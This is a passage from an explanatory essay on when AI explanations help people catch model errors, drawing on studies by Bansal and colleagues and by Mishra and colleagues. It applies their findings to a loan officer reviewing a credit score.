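Explanations seem to help more when people can easily check the AI's advice. On the book reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy by 5% in cases where the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Some participants also used the highlighted words to read faster, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. On the law school questions, where checking an argument takes effort, only 2% reported using the explanations to check the AI, and explanations made its errors more harmful. These tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive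 at best. But Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research that supports the same conclusion, finding that people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they got an explanation.

For Ana's case, this suggests giving the date of the missed payment and a link to the account record, rather than showing only "missed payment: −11.25". The apartment experiments also suggest asking the officer for an independent judgement before showing the score. A lender could test both ideas on its own staff, as long as the model is wrong in some of the test cases.
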